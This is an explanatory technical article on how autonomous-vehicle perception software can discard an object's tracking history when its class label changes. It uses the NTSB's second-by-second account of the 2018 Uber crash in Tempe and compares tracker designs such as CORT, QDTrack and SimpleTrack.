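# Why perception systems that keep revising an object's label can lose its history

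## From sensor readings to a braking decision

An automated vehicle repeats one cycle many times a second. Its sensors measure the surroundings, its software works out what is nearby and where each object is heading, and the vehicle then steers, accelerates or brakes accordingly. The software also gives each object a label, or class, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian. This label can change from moment to moment because a distant or partly hidden object may resemble different types in successive sensor readings.

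Changing an object's label is harmless in itself, but it becomes dangerous if the software also discards its measurements of the object's movement. An Uber test vehicle was running software with this fault when it struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described the software in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and the more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*.

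Uber's software was a chain of modules, each passing its results to the next. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software, calls this the traditional design and divides its work on other road users into detection, tracking and prediction. These steps come after sensing and before planning and braking.

### Sensing and detection

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Uber's vehicle carried one lidar on its roof, with a range of more than 100 metres in every direction. Radar does the same timing with radio waves. Each of the vehicle's eight radars alternated between a narrow scan that reached 180 metres and a wider one that reached 65. Cameras supply images. The robotaxi company Waymo writes in its post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that the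 three kinds of sensor complement each other because lidar captures geometry precisely, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures velocity and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

Radar measures velocity only towards or away from the sensor, and a person crossing at a right angle ahead of the car has almost no velocity in that direction. The system has to calculate the person's crossing speed by comparing their positions at different times.

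A detection is a report that something is at a certain place, based on sensor readings from one moment, called a frame. The detection step takes in a single frame and outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a shape and usually a label. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the detectors process each frame separately and a later module links the frames, according to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*. The default detector is a neural network that searches the lidar points in a square extending 76.8 metres ahead of the vehicle, behind it and to either side.

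Labelling normally happens in the same step. Uber's software had three named types (vehicle, pedestrian and bicyclist) and a fourth, "other", for unknown objects. Autoware has twelve, including animal, hazard and unknown. Autoware's *Perception* describes an object record that stores a probability with each label, so one object can be listed as 60 per cent likely to be a pedestrian and 40 per cent likely to be a bicycle. A detector can also work without labels. One of Autoware's methods groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and gives each cluster a shape.

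### Linking detections over time

A single detection doesn't include an object's past positions, so to find out how the object moves, the software keeps a track, which is a lasting record of the object's identity, positions, estimated speed and label. The past positions in the track are the object's tracking history.

Data association means deciding which new detection belongs to which existing track. Autoware's tracker, *multi_object_tracker*, first predicts where each tracked object should be by now, then looks for a detection nearby. It updates matched tracks, deletes old or overlapping ones, and starts new ones where needed. It publishes the results ten times a second. A track can continue through a short gap in detections because its default lifetime is one second.

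Motion estimation then calculates speed and direction from the matched positions and their times. It usually uses a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate of position and speed by weighing a prediction against a new measurement.

For example, a person walks across the road at 1.5 metres per second, ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph). A new frame arrives every tenth of a second. Whether the car should brake depends on how far the person still is from the strip of road the car is about to cover.

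| Frame | Person to the car's strip | Car to the crossing point | Positions in the track | Estimated walking speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 m | 49.5 m | 1 | unknown |
| 2 | 3.85 m | 48.0 m | 2 | 1.5 m/s, very uncertain |
| 3 | 3.70 m | 46.5 m | 3 | 1.5 m/s, less uncertain |
| 4 | 3.55 m | 45.0 m | 4 | 1.5 m/s, fairly reliable |

In each frame, the software computes a new detection, including the person's position and label. It carries over the person's identity, earlier positions and running estimate of speed. Keeping the earlier positions quickly makes the speed estimate more accurate. If each measured position may be wrong by 5 centimetres, a speed calculated from frames 1 and 2 may be wrong by 1 metre per second, which is most of the person's walking speed. A speed calculated from frames 1 and 4 may be wrong by only a third of a metre per second, because the same position errors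 are spread over three times the interval.

### Path prediction, planning and braking

Path prediction forecasts where an object will be over the next few seconds. It uses the object's track, its label and usually a map to produce one or more possible paths. Autoware attaches a confidence to each path.

Many predictors also use a goal, an assumed intention based on the object's label. Uber's software generally gave an object labeled "vehicle" in a travel lane the goal of following that lane in the direction of traffic. It combined this goal with the tracking history to generate several possible paths. Objects labeled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software could predict a crossing from their observed speed if it continually detected them as pedestrians.

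The planner compares the predicted paths with the car's own. In the example, the car will reach the crossing point in 3 seconds. By then the person will have walked another 4.5 metres and will be 0.95 metres inside the car's strip, close to the middle of the car. The paths meet, so the planner has to change the car's motion. Gentle braking is enough, because a steady deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared stops the car within the remaining 45 metres. Uber's software also modified its motion plan when paths intersected. If gradual changes were not enough, it started a separate procedure for avoiding hazards. It treated a need to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared as an emergency.

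### Why the software uses labels

The walking example could work without a label from the second frame onwards. Designers use labels anyway because cars, cyclists and pedestrians move differently. A car cannot slide sideways and takes time to turn or stop, while a pedestrian can turn or stop within a step. Autoware therefore keeps separate motion models for pedestrians, bicycles and cars.

A label is most useful before the software has seen much movement. In frame 1 the speed is unknown, so the predictor can use only the label and the map. The clearest case is a person standing still beside a crosswalk, whose past positions don't indicate whether they will cross. Autoware's *map based prediction* module assumes that a pedestrian or bicycle stopped near a crosswalk intends to cross. If the crosswalk is within reach, the module adds a path to the other side.

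Knowing an object's type also helps prevent false alarms, in which the software reports a hazard that isn't there and may brake hard. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists newspapers, plastic bags, water splashes and smoke among the things a car need not avoid.

These are good reasons to let a label influence the first guess, but not to let it outweigh several seconds of measured movement.

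### Two places where history can be lost

Suppose that in a fifth frame the detector labels the same person a bicycle. The new detection lies 3.40 metres from the car's strip, exactly where a steady walk would put it. Later data may overturn a judgement about an object's type, but this does not invalidate the positions already observed. Whatever the object is, it has moved from 4.00 to 3.40 metres from the strip in the last four-tenths of a second.

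A change of label can be a sign that the tracker has matched a detection to the wrong object. It may have added a real bicycle passing close by to a person's track, in which case the old positions are not the bicycle's. But if the new detection falls where the track predicted, the simpler explanation is one object with an uncertain label.

Software can nonetheless lose or disregard the tracking history at this point, which is a history reset. It can happen in the tracker. Matching rules often depend on the label, as Autoware's limits on distance and size do, and a strict rule may keep a "bicycle" detection out of a "pedestrian" track. The tracker then starts a new track with a single position and no speed, while the old one goes unmatched and expires. (Autoware guards against this particular switch by running its pedestrian and bicycle models side by side.)

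The reset can also happen in the predictor, which may not use an object's earlier positions even though the tracker has kept them. The NTSB's account of Uber's software mostly fits this fault. The system tracked the pedestrian until the crash, but after each change of label it no longer used her tracking history to predict her path.

Some predictors store object histories themselves, which makes the two faults harder to separate. A learned predictor that comes with Autoware accumulates each object's history and deletes it when the object is missing from the latest update. If the tracker gave the person a new identity, a predictor like this would probably drop the old history too.

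With either fault, the planner receives a bicycle with no known speed, which the predictor may treat as stationary or expect to follow its lane. Neither path enters the car's strip, so neither would cause the planner to brake. Fixing the tracker requires different matching rules, whereas fixing the predictor requires using an existing track differently. Uber changed how its software used existing tracks after the crash. The NTSB reports that the revised software used all previous locations of an object even when its label changed.

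### Systems that learn the steps together

A chain of modules is fairly easy to inspect, because engineers can read what passes from one module to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) adds that developers can debug and replace each part independently. But detection errors spread into tracking and prediction, and useful information is lost at every hand-over, as Stratil and colleagues explain. Many developers have therefore moved to networks that learn several steps together. In the purest version, called end-to-end, one network turns raw sensor data into a planned path or steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies developing such systems.

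A jointly trained system may or may not keep tracks. Stratil and colleagues distinguish explicit tracking, in which each object has a persistent identity, from implicit tracking, in which the network stores information about the past in its internal numbers without assigning identities. Explicit tracking can also be learned. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey, describes MOTR, a network that carries a "track query" for each known object from frame to frame. The query is a set of learned numbers that encodes the object's history, and the network uses it to find the object again.

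Waymo's system lies between the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts are trained together. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and still outputs a list of objects, along with more detailed learned descriptions. A separate layer of software checks every path the model proposes. Waymo does not say there whether each object keeps an identity between frames. Autoware has moved less far from a chain of separate modules. According to its *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, that chain remains the default in version 2.0.0, and the optional learned planner still reads tracked objects.

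An end-to-end network with implicit tracking has no separate predictor to discard a track when the label changes. This removes the fault in Uber's software, but the network can lose objects in other ways. In *BeyondSight*, Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that most end-to-end systems tie an object's existence to what the sensors register at that moment, so an object hidden behind a parked van fades or vanishes from the network's internal picture. In nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, about 30 per cent of road users are completely hidden at any given moment. The researchers altered one such system to carry each object forward without new image evidence. Its score for detecting hidden objects rose from 0 to 0.249 out of 1, and its planning error fell by about 11 per cent.

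Their experiment concerned hidden objects and did not test label changes. Label changes are also harder to test in a network without explicit tracks, because engineers have no list of past positions to compare before and after the change.

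## The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was walking east across the northbound side of North Mill Avenue in Tempe, pushing a bicycle at her left side. She was crossing from the central median at a point with no crosswalk. Two left-turn lanes were starting to form next to the median, with two through lanes beyond them. Uber's test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was approaching in the right-hand through lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The software had been driving for 19 minutes, with a human operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and the software reported no sensor failures.

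Uber gave the NTSB the vehicle's recorded data and played back the sensor readings, and investigators used these to build the timeline below. Each label and predicted path lasted until the next one in the table. "Stationary" means the software expected the object to stay where it was.

| Time before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path | System action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None | Radar makes the first detection and estimates the object's speed |
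| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects an unknown object, with no history and no known speed |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary | Label changes; no history available |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | Software uses tracking history and a lane-following goal |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternates several times between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left through lane | History unavailable at each change |
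| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary | Label changes; no history available |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | Software uses tracking history and a lane-following goal |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path | Software plans to steer around the object on the right |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Steering plan no longer possible; emergency detected; action suppression (a one-second delay in braking) begins |
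| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Delay ends; software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel, which disengages the software |
| 0 s | 39 mph | – | – | Impact |

The speeds fell because the software was slowing the car for a right turn at the next intersection, under a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before impact. It had not begun to brake for her by 1.5 seconds before impact.

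At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected the emergency only because she was already in the SUV's lane. It had just labelled her a bicycle again and wrongly predicted that the bicycle would travel along the lane. Three-tenths of a second earlier, it had classified her as a stationary object and planned to pass on the right, the direction she was walking in.

If she walked steadily, she was moving at roughly 1.6 metres per second. She was about 3 metres from the median when the radar first detected her, and the lane widths put the middle of the SUV's lane about 12 metres from the median. This pace fits the NTSB's finding that she had just entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before the crash, when the SUV was 74 metres from the point of impact.

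The first official account was the NTSB's preliminary report, covered in Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). It gave the labels as unknown object, then vehicle, then bicycle, and put the system's recognition of the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact. The final timeline has at least seven label changes, compared with two in the preliminary report, and also records what happened to the tracking history at each one.

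### The rule on tracking history

After the software changed an object's label, it no longer considered that object's tracking history when generating new trajectories, according to both the final report and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The prediction then depended on the goal attached to the new label.

If the label stayed the same in later readings, the system used the object's history again. This took 0.3 seconds after the change to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds before impact, and 0.1 seconds after the change to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds before impact.

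The software treated some new labels differently from others. According to the NTSB, it could assign an object newly labelled a bicycle the goal of following its lane, even if the object had no history. It did so 1.2 seconds before impact, but at 2.6 seconds it had predicted that a newly labelled bicycle would stay still. The NTSB doesn't explain the difference, but cautions that path prediction was complex and relied on numerous factors that its timeline leaves out.

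The first loss of history, at 5.2 seconds, may have had another cause. The radar had detected her 0.4 seconds earlier and estimated her speed. When the label changed from "vehicle" to "other", the sensor supplying the detection also changed, from radar to lidar. The *Vehicle Automation Report* describes this as the lidar's first detection of the object, which by itself could explain the missing history. *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver*, a commentary based on the preliminary findings, suggested that the system might not have recognised the radar and lidar targets as the same obstacle. If so, the radar's speed estimate was lost because the system failed to combine the data from the two sensors, and keeping the label stable would not have prevented that.

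### Which module lost the history

In its summary of the investigation, the NTSB writes that the system "continued to track the pedestrian until the crash". But in its analysis of the software, the NTSB writes that each time the label changed, the system "perceived the pedestrian as a new object without considering its location history".

These statements can both be true if the summary uses "track" loosely. The sensors may have detected her almost continuously while the tracker started a new record at each label change. Or the tracker may have kept one record throughout, while the predictor did not use the older positions in it. The wording of the history rule supports the second explanation, because it concerns what the software considered when generating trajectories. The timeline is more ambiguous, because it describes the history as "unavailable" after a label change, which could mean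 that the tracker had deleted it or that the predictor could not access it.

The descriptions of Uber's repair don't settle the matter, because together they cover nearly every module from the sensors to the predictor. The *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the change under path prediction but also mentions changes to how the system combined sensor data. The final report adds that Uber modified how the system "classifies and tracks detected objects".

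When the system started using the object's history again at 2.5 seconds, that history may have included everything since the first detection, or only the positions since the label became "bicycle" a tenth of a second earlier. In the first case, the predictor had about three seconds of sideways movement available and still predicted that she would follow the lane. In the second, it had almost no history to use at that moment. The object's identity number in each frame would show which case was true, but the published timeline doesn't include one.

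### Three causes of the failed prediction

The NTSB gives three reasons why the software could not predict her path correctly:

- It never labelled her a pedestrian.
- It did not use tracking history when an object's label had changed.
- It had no goal for a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

Fixing only one of these faults would not always have helped. Adding a goal of crossing mid-block would have made no difference by itself, because the software would have assigned it only to pedestrians and it never labelled her as one. A steady pedestrian label might have been enough even without that goal, because the software could then have predicted the crossing from her observed speed. If the label had alternated between pedestrian and bicycle, each change would have removed the history that prediction needed.

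It's less clear why the system never labeled her a "pedestrian". The NTSB's account of the recorded data attributes this to her location, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the system was not designed to account for jaywalking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* similarly reported that the car "could not recognize all pedestrians".

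But elsewhere the NTSB writes that the software could detect and identify pedestrians but did not include jaywalking as a possible goal for them. The provision for predicting mid-block crossings from observed speed would also have been pointless if the software could not label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. More likely, the software could apply the label there but failed to. The NTSB calls object identification "a challenging task" for any automated driving system.

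### How much the changing labels explain

Short accounts of the crash tend to focus on the labels. At the NTSB's public meeting, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the system had "waffled" between vehicle, bicycle and other, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *NTSB discusses findings on self-driving Uber crash that killed a Tempe woman*. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems that act with some autonomy, attributes the crash to repeated misclassification, disabled emergency braking and an inattentive driver, but its summary doesn't mention that the system lost the object's history.

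Label instability does not seem to fully explain the wrong predictions. Twice in the timeline, the label held steady for a second or more, and the prediction was wrong both times.

The label "other" lasted from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds, during which she walked about 1.6 metres at her estimated pace. The timeline's data points seem to have been a tenth of a second apart, so the software would have received about ten positions. Throughout, it predicted that she would stay still, as it did for any object labelled "other". According to the final report's entry for 1.5 seconds, the object had no history because it was labelled as unknown.

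The label "bicycle" lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. After the first tenth of a second, the software used tracking history again. For the next second it predicted that she would travel along the left through lane, while she walked from about the middle of that lane to its right-hand edge.

Measurement error is unlikely to explain this. If each position was wrong by at most 5 centimetres, as in the earlier walking example, a speed calculated over one second would be wrong by at most 0.1 metres per second. Even with errors of 20 centimetres, her sideways movement would have been unmistakable. The rules attached to the labels were therefore overriding observed motion even when the label stayed the same.

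Those two periods cover 2.1 of the 4 seconds between the lidar's first detection and the emergency. For another 1.1 seconds, the software alternated rapidly between "vehicle" and "other". Each change of label returned the prediction to stationary, and each time the label held, the software predicted travel along the left lane. Both predictions were wrong, so a steady "vehicle" or "other" label would only have kept the software on one of them.

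The history rule may still have contributed to the crash. The NTSB did not publish how much weight the software gave to goals and to past positions, so three uninterrupted seconds of sideways movement might have outweighed the lane-following goal, even though one second did not. But more history would have made no difference for an object labelled "other" unless Uber had also changed the rule that treated it as stationary.

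Safety engineers discussing press coverage of the crash on a mailing list also objected to the role of labels. Peter Ladkin, a professor in Bielefeld, noted that restarting the trajectory at each new label left no room for a rule for reacting to any moving object. Driscoll (2019) replied in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, questioning the field's preoccupation with classification and suggesting that a car mainly needs to distinguish objects it must not hit from harmless ones such as plastic bags.

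### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It did not name the history rule, or any other software fault, as the probable cause.

The phone was streaming a television show. In-car video showed the operator looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported.

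The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and about five months before the crash it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

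In these findings, the NTSB treated the prediction failure as a risk that Uber should have managed. It expected an experimental system to make mistakes, so it examined what other protection was in place when this one did. Only the operator remained, because Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and that software was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

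Uber also had reason to anticipate this mistake. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing mid-block. The company used motorised dummies to train operators for hazards such as jaywalking pedestrians, but its software had no goal to represent a pedestrian who was jaywalking.

### Uber's repair and the re-simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018 with revised software. Unlike the old version, the new software kept an object's previous locations when its label changed and could assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.

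The NTSB asked Uber what difference the changes would have made in Tempe, so Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version would have detected her and correctly labelled her a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It would have predicted that she was crossing into the SUV's path and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before that impact. According to the final report, this would have prevented the crash. A steady deceleration of less than 3 metres per second squared, less than half of what Uber's software had counted as emergency braking, would have stopped the SUV from that distance before it reached her.

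The result is good evidence that the revised system as a whole would have handled this crossing, but much weaker evidence about the history rule, because the September version included other changes. One was that it correctly labelled her a pedestrian. With that label, the software could give her the goal of crossing the road, and it might have predicted her path even if it still discarded history after each label change. The simulation therefore doesn't establish what the new rule would have done with the original sequence of wrong labels.

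Uber's road tests could not fill that gap quickly, because when the NTSB completed its report in November 2019, the company was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. To isolate the effect of the history rule, Uber would have had to feed the old labels into the new path predictor, and the NTSB reports no such test.

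## How a new label can break the match with an old track

The NTSB's timeline does not show whether Uber's tracker started a new record of the pedestrian after each label change. Some trackers do, because their matching rules depend on the label. In *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2024) say that ByteTrack and GHOST match only within each class, and warn that a wrong label can easily interrupt a track.

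### Choosing the cheapest matches

Data association has four steps. The tracker predicts each track's state at the time of the new frame, computes a mismatch score for every pair of a track and a detection, rules out implausible pairs, and picks the set of one-to-one matches with the lowest total score.

The cost measures how badly a detection fits a track. It can be based on the distance between the predicted and detected positions, or on how much the boxes around the predicted and detected objects overlap. In *SimpleTrack*, a study of 3D tracking, Pang, Li and Wang (2021) found weaknesses in both measures. Overlap can't be used to compare boxes that don't touch, and such boxes are common when a track has just begun or an object moves abruptly. Distance ignores which way a box is facing, so a false detection nearby can have a lower cost than the right one. Their tracker uses a modified overlap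 measure that still gives a usable value when the boxes are apart. The value runs from −1 to 1, and the tracker allows a match only if it is above −0.5.

The last step is known as the assignment problem. Cittadini, De Siena and Buttazzo (2024), in *CORT*, write it as:

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every track i, and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every detection j

Here cᵢⱼ is the cost of matching track i with detection j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the tracker makes that match and 0 otherwise. The two conditions require each track to match exactly one detection, and vice versa. If the numbers of tracks and detections differ, the tracker makes them equal by adding dummy tracks or detections, whose matching cost is higher than that of any real pair. A detection matched with a dummy may be a new object, while a track matched with a dummy has no detection in this frame.

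Many trackers match new detections to old tracks with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairs with the lowest total mismatch. Others repeatedly take the remaining pair with the smallest mismatch. Pang and colleagues found that this simpler method works better when mismatch is measured as distance, possibly because a few very large distances can distort the total.

### One frame, with and without a label rule

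In the fifth frame of the walking example, the detector labels the person a bicycle. Suppose a cyclist is riding nearby, a car is parked further off, and the tracker already has a track for each of the three. The new detections are A (the person, labelled "bicycle"), B (the cyclist, labelled "bicycle") and C (the parked car, labelled "vehicle"). The tracker compares each track with each detection by measuring the distance in metres between the predicted and detected positions.

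| Track | Detection A, "bicycle" | Detection B, "bicycle" | Detection C, "vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.1 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Bicycle | 1.5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Vehicle | 6.4 | 4.7 | 0.1 |

If the tracker allows no match over more than 2 metres, the vehicle track can only take C. That leaves two ways to assign A and B to the pedestrian and bicycle tracks. Matching A to the pedestrian and B to the bicycle gives a total of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, while the reverse gives 1.8 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 3.4. The tracker picks the smaller total, so the person's track gains a fifth position despite the wrong label.

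If we add a rule that a track may accept only detections with its own label, the tracker can apply it by giving every forbidden pair a cost of 10, far above the cost of any allowed pair. It treats pairs more than 2 metres apart the same way.

| Track | Detection A, "bicycle" | Detection B, "bicycle" | Detection C, "vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bicycle | 1.5 | 0.2 | 10 |
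| Vehicle | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

The lowest total is 10 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 10.3, again with the pedestrian paired with A. But a cost of 10 means the pair is forbidden, so the tracker discards it. This leaves the person's track without a detection in this frame and detection A without a track, although A lies 10 centimetres from the predicted position. The tracker has to start a new track for A.

The rule can also damage a neighbour's track. Suppose the person hides the cyclist from the sensors in this frame, so detection B is missing. Without the rule, the pedestrian track still takes A, and the bicycle track goes without a detection. The rule allows only the bicycle track to take A, and 1.5 metres is within the limit, so the bicycle track jumps to the person and brings the cyclist's speed and history with it.

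### Coasting, expiry and confirmation

A track without a detection coasts, meaning the tracker moves it along at its last estimated speed. If it goes too long without a match, the tracker deletes it. A new track usually starts as tentative because the detection may be false, and the tracker confirms it once enough further detections match it. One exception is MathWorks' *trackerGNN*, a tracking component for the engineering software MATLAB, which confirms a new track immediately if the detection has a known class. An object with a new label could then have a confirmed track with only one position in it.

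The table below shows the example case if the person's label stays "bicycle". It assumes that the system processes ten frames a second, confirms a track after three measurements and drops it after one second without a match. Autoware has listed the last two values among its defaults.

| Time since the label change | Old pedestrian track | New bicycle track |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Starts coasting | Tentative, with one position and no speed |
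| 0.2 s | Still coasting | Confirmed, with three positions |
| 1.0 s | Expires | Has eleven positions |

In this case, the reset does limited harm. The coasting track still represents a person walking across the road, so the planner can keep using it for most of a second. By the time it expires, the new track has a second of its own history. Until then, one person has two tracks, possibly with different predicted paths, and the old track becomes less accurate. If its speed was wrong by a third of a metre per second, as in the earlier example, it drifts a third of a metre in a second. If the person stops just as the label changes, the track ends up 1.5 metres away from them.

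A shorter track lifetime makes the loss more serious, because the old track may expire before the new one has a useful speed estimate. Frequent label changes also make it worse. In CORT, a tentative track must match in several consecutive frames to be confirmed, and the tracker deletes it if it misses one. A label that lasts only two frames may therefore never produce a confirmed track. The object then depends on an old track that no detection is correcting.

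The old track can resume if the original label returns in time. *QDTrack* (Fischer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows a pickup truck that changes identity when its label switches between "truck" and "car". The paper's tracker recognises the truck again once the labels agree. The resumed track keeps its earlier positions but has a gap.

Autoware may no longer use a fixed track lifetime. In *chore(autoware_multi_object_tracker): refactoring association algorithms*, contributor technolojin (2026) proposed deleting the lifetime setting as obsolete because the tracker now uses uncertainty to decide how long to keep a track. Under such a rule, a track with a well-established speed could last longer without a new detection than one that had just begun. The proposal was still open in April 2026.

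Trackers often lose an object because its track ends early. Pang and colleagues examined every identity switch, meaning a change in the track attached to one object, in tests on Waymo's public driving data. In 95 per cent of vehicle switches and 91 per cent of pedestrian switches, the old track had ended too soon and a new one had replaced it. In the rest, a track had jumped to a different object. Many tracks ended early because the object was partly hidden or returned few lidar points. A strict label rule can also leave a track without detections while the sensors still pick up the object.

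### Why designers restrict matches by label

One reason to match each class separately, as CORT does, is speed. The work in the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the number of objects, so several small problems are quicker to solve than one large one. For two cars, two buses and two motorbikes, a single table needs 36 entries and about 6³ = 216 steps. Three separate tables need 12 entries in total and about 3 × 2³ = 24 steps, or the time of 8 steps if three processor cores work in parallel.

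Cittadini and colleagues found that CORT took 1.56 milliseconds in this case, compared with 12.51 for DeepSORT, an older tracker that matches all classes together. Most of that gain came from running the slower comparison of objects' appearance only on tracks that box overlap had failed to match. With six cars, where there is only one class, CORT still took 1.94 milliseconds against DeepSORT's 11.42. With six motorbikes it took 2.27 milliseconds, so splitting by class saved about 0.4 to 0.7 milliseconds for six objects. That is under one per cent of the time between frames in the walking example, although the saving would grow in a crowded scene.

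The other reason for requiring labels to match is to avoid swaps between neighbouring objects. Suppose a van hides a pedestrian just as a cyclist who has no track yet rides into view a metre away. A tracker that ignores labels may attach the cyclist to the pedestrian's track. Requiring a match prevents this if both labels are right.

Some class-specific rules only change how the tracker measures a fit. One tracking package for ROS, a widely used toolkit for robot software, uses a more tolerant measure for people than for cars. A person's box is so small that it may barely overlap with that person's box in the next frame. Cars have large, stable boxes, and the tolerant measure could cause identity switches among them.

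CORT's advantage over its rivals seems to come from comparing appearance, so its results don't show that splitting by class reduces identity switches. On KITTI, a public collection of driving videos, CORT made 184 identity switches among cars, compared with 242 for ByteTrack and 237 for DeepSORT. Without the appearance comparison, it made 256, more than either rival. Among people, removing the comparison raised its switches from 263 to 348, compared with 324 for ByteTrack and 312 for DeepSORT. A fair test of splitting by class would run the same tracker with and without it, changing nothing else.

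### The car that became a bus

Cittadini and colleagues consider how a wrong label would affect their tracker, CORT. In their example, CORT is following five objects correctly when the detector mistakes a car for a bus, then gets the label right again three frames later. When the label first changes, the car's track has no matching detection and the "bus" has no matching track, so CORT creates a tentative bus track and lets the car's track coast. They assume that a new track needs five frames for confirmation, so the bus track would never be confirmed. The car's track would resume with its history if it was allowed to coast for long enough.

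They use the example to compare computing costs, and conclude that separate tables remain smaller than a single one even during the error. They assume the match fails in both designs, but a tracker that matches all classes together could still have linked the "bus" to the car's track, because the detection would be in the expected place. The example therefore leaves out the main disadvantage of splitting by class.

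Their remedy is to raise the minimum confidence score a detection needs before the tracker will use it. They consider unstable detections very unlikely to score high. The filter would also remove some correct detections, but they argue that this is not a major issue because the Kalman filter can carry a confirmed track across a few missing frames.

Filtering out detections with the wrong label is reasonable when the error lasts three frames, but it also discards their positions, which may still be accurate. It works only while the track can coast, meaning continue on predicted positions without new detections. In the Tempe crash, two of the labels lasted a second or more, which would be at least ten frames at ten frames a second.

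There is also evidence for keeping low-scoring detections rather than raising the threshold to discard them. Pang and colleagues used such detections only to keep existing tracks from being dropped. If one appeared where a track was predicted to be, the tracker kept the track but did not use the detection's poor measurements to update the track's motion. The rate of identity switches fell from 0.46 to 0.08 per cent for vehicles and from 0.96 to 0.42 per cent for pedestrians. Their experiment concerned low scores, not wrong labels, but it suggests that a doubtful detection in the right place is worth keeping.

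### How often label changes break tracks

QDTrack, the tracker that lost the pickup truck, recognises objects by appearance alone but links two detections only if their labels agree. Fischer and colleagues describe another failure, in which something hides a cyclist's bicycle, the label changes from "rider" to "pedestrian", and the tracker cannot connect the two detections of the same person. A person pushing a bicycle, as in Tempe, is similarly ambiguous.

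The paper is not entirely consistent about how common this is. It presents the pickup truck as an example of one of the tracker's two most common kinds of failure, but an appendix says wrong categories are less frequent than missed objects and false detections. The paper also reports that most label changes stay within a broader category, as between car and truck.

Qin and colleagues tested a tracker that links detections even when their labels differ, then gives the whole track its most frequent label. They compared results with and without these two features on BDD100K, a large collection of dashboard-camera videos.

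| Label | Identity switches without the changes | Reduction with the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rider | 52 | 44.2% |
| Bus | 70 | 35.7% |
| Motorcycle | 11 | 27.3% |
| Truck | 219 | 12.3% |
| Car | 6,018 | 1.6% |
| Pedestrian | 2,236 | 1.2% |
| Bicycle | 144 | 0.7% |
| All labels | 8,750 | 2.8% |

The benefit was large for types that a detector easily confuses and small for everything else. The total number of switches fell from 8,750 to 8,503. Cars and pedestrians account for most of the switches, and most of those must have had other causes. The percentages for rarer types also depend on few cases. For riders, switches fell from 52 to 29.

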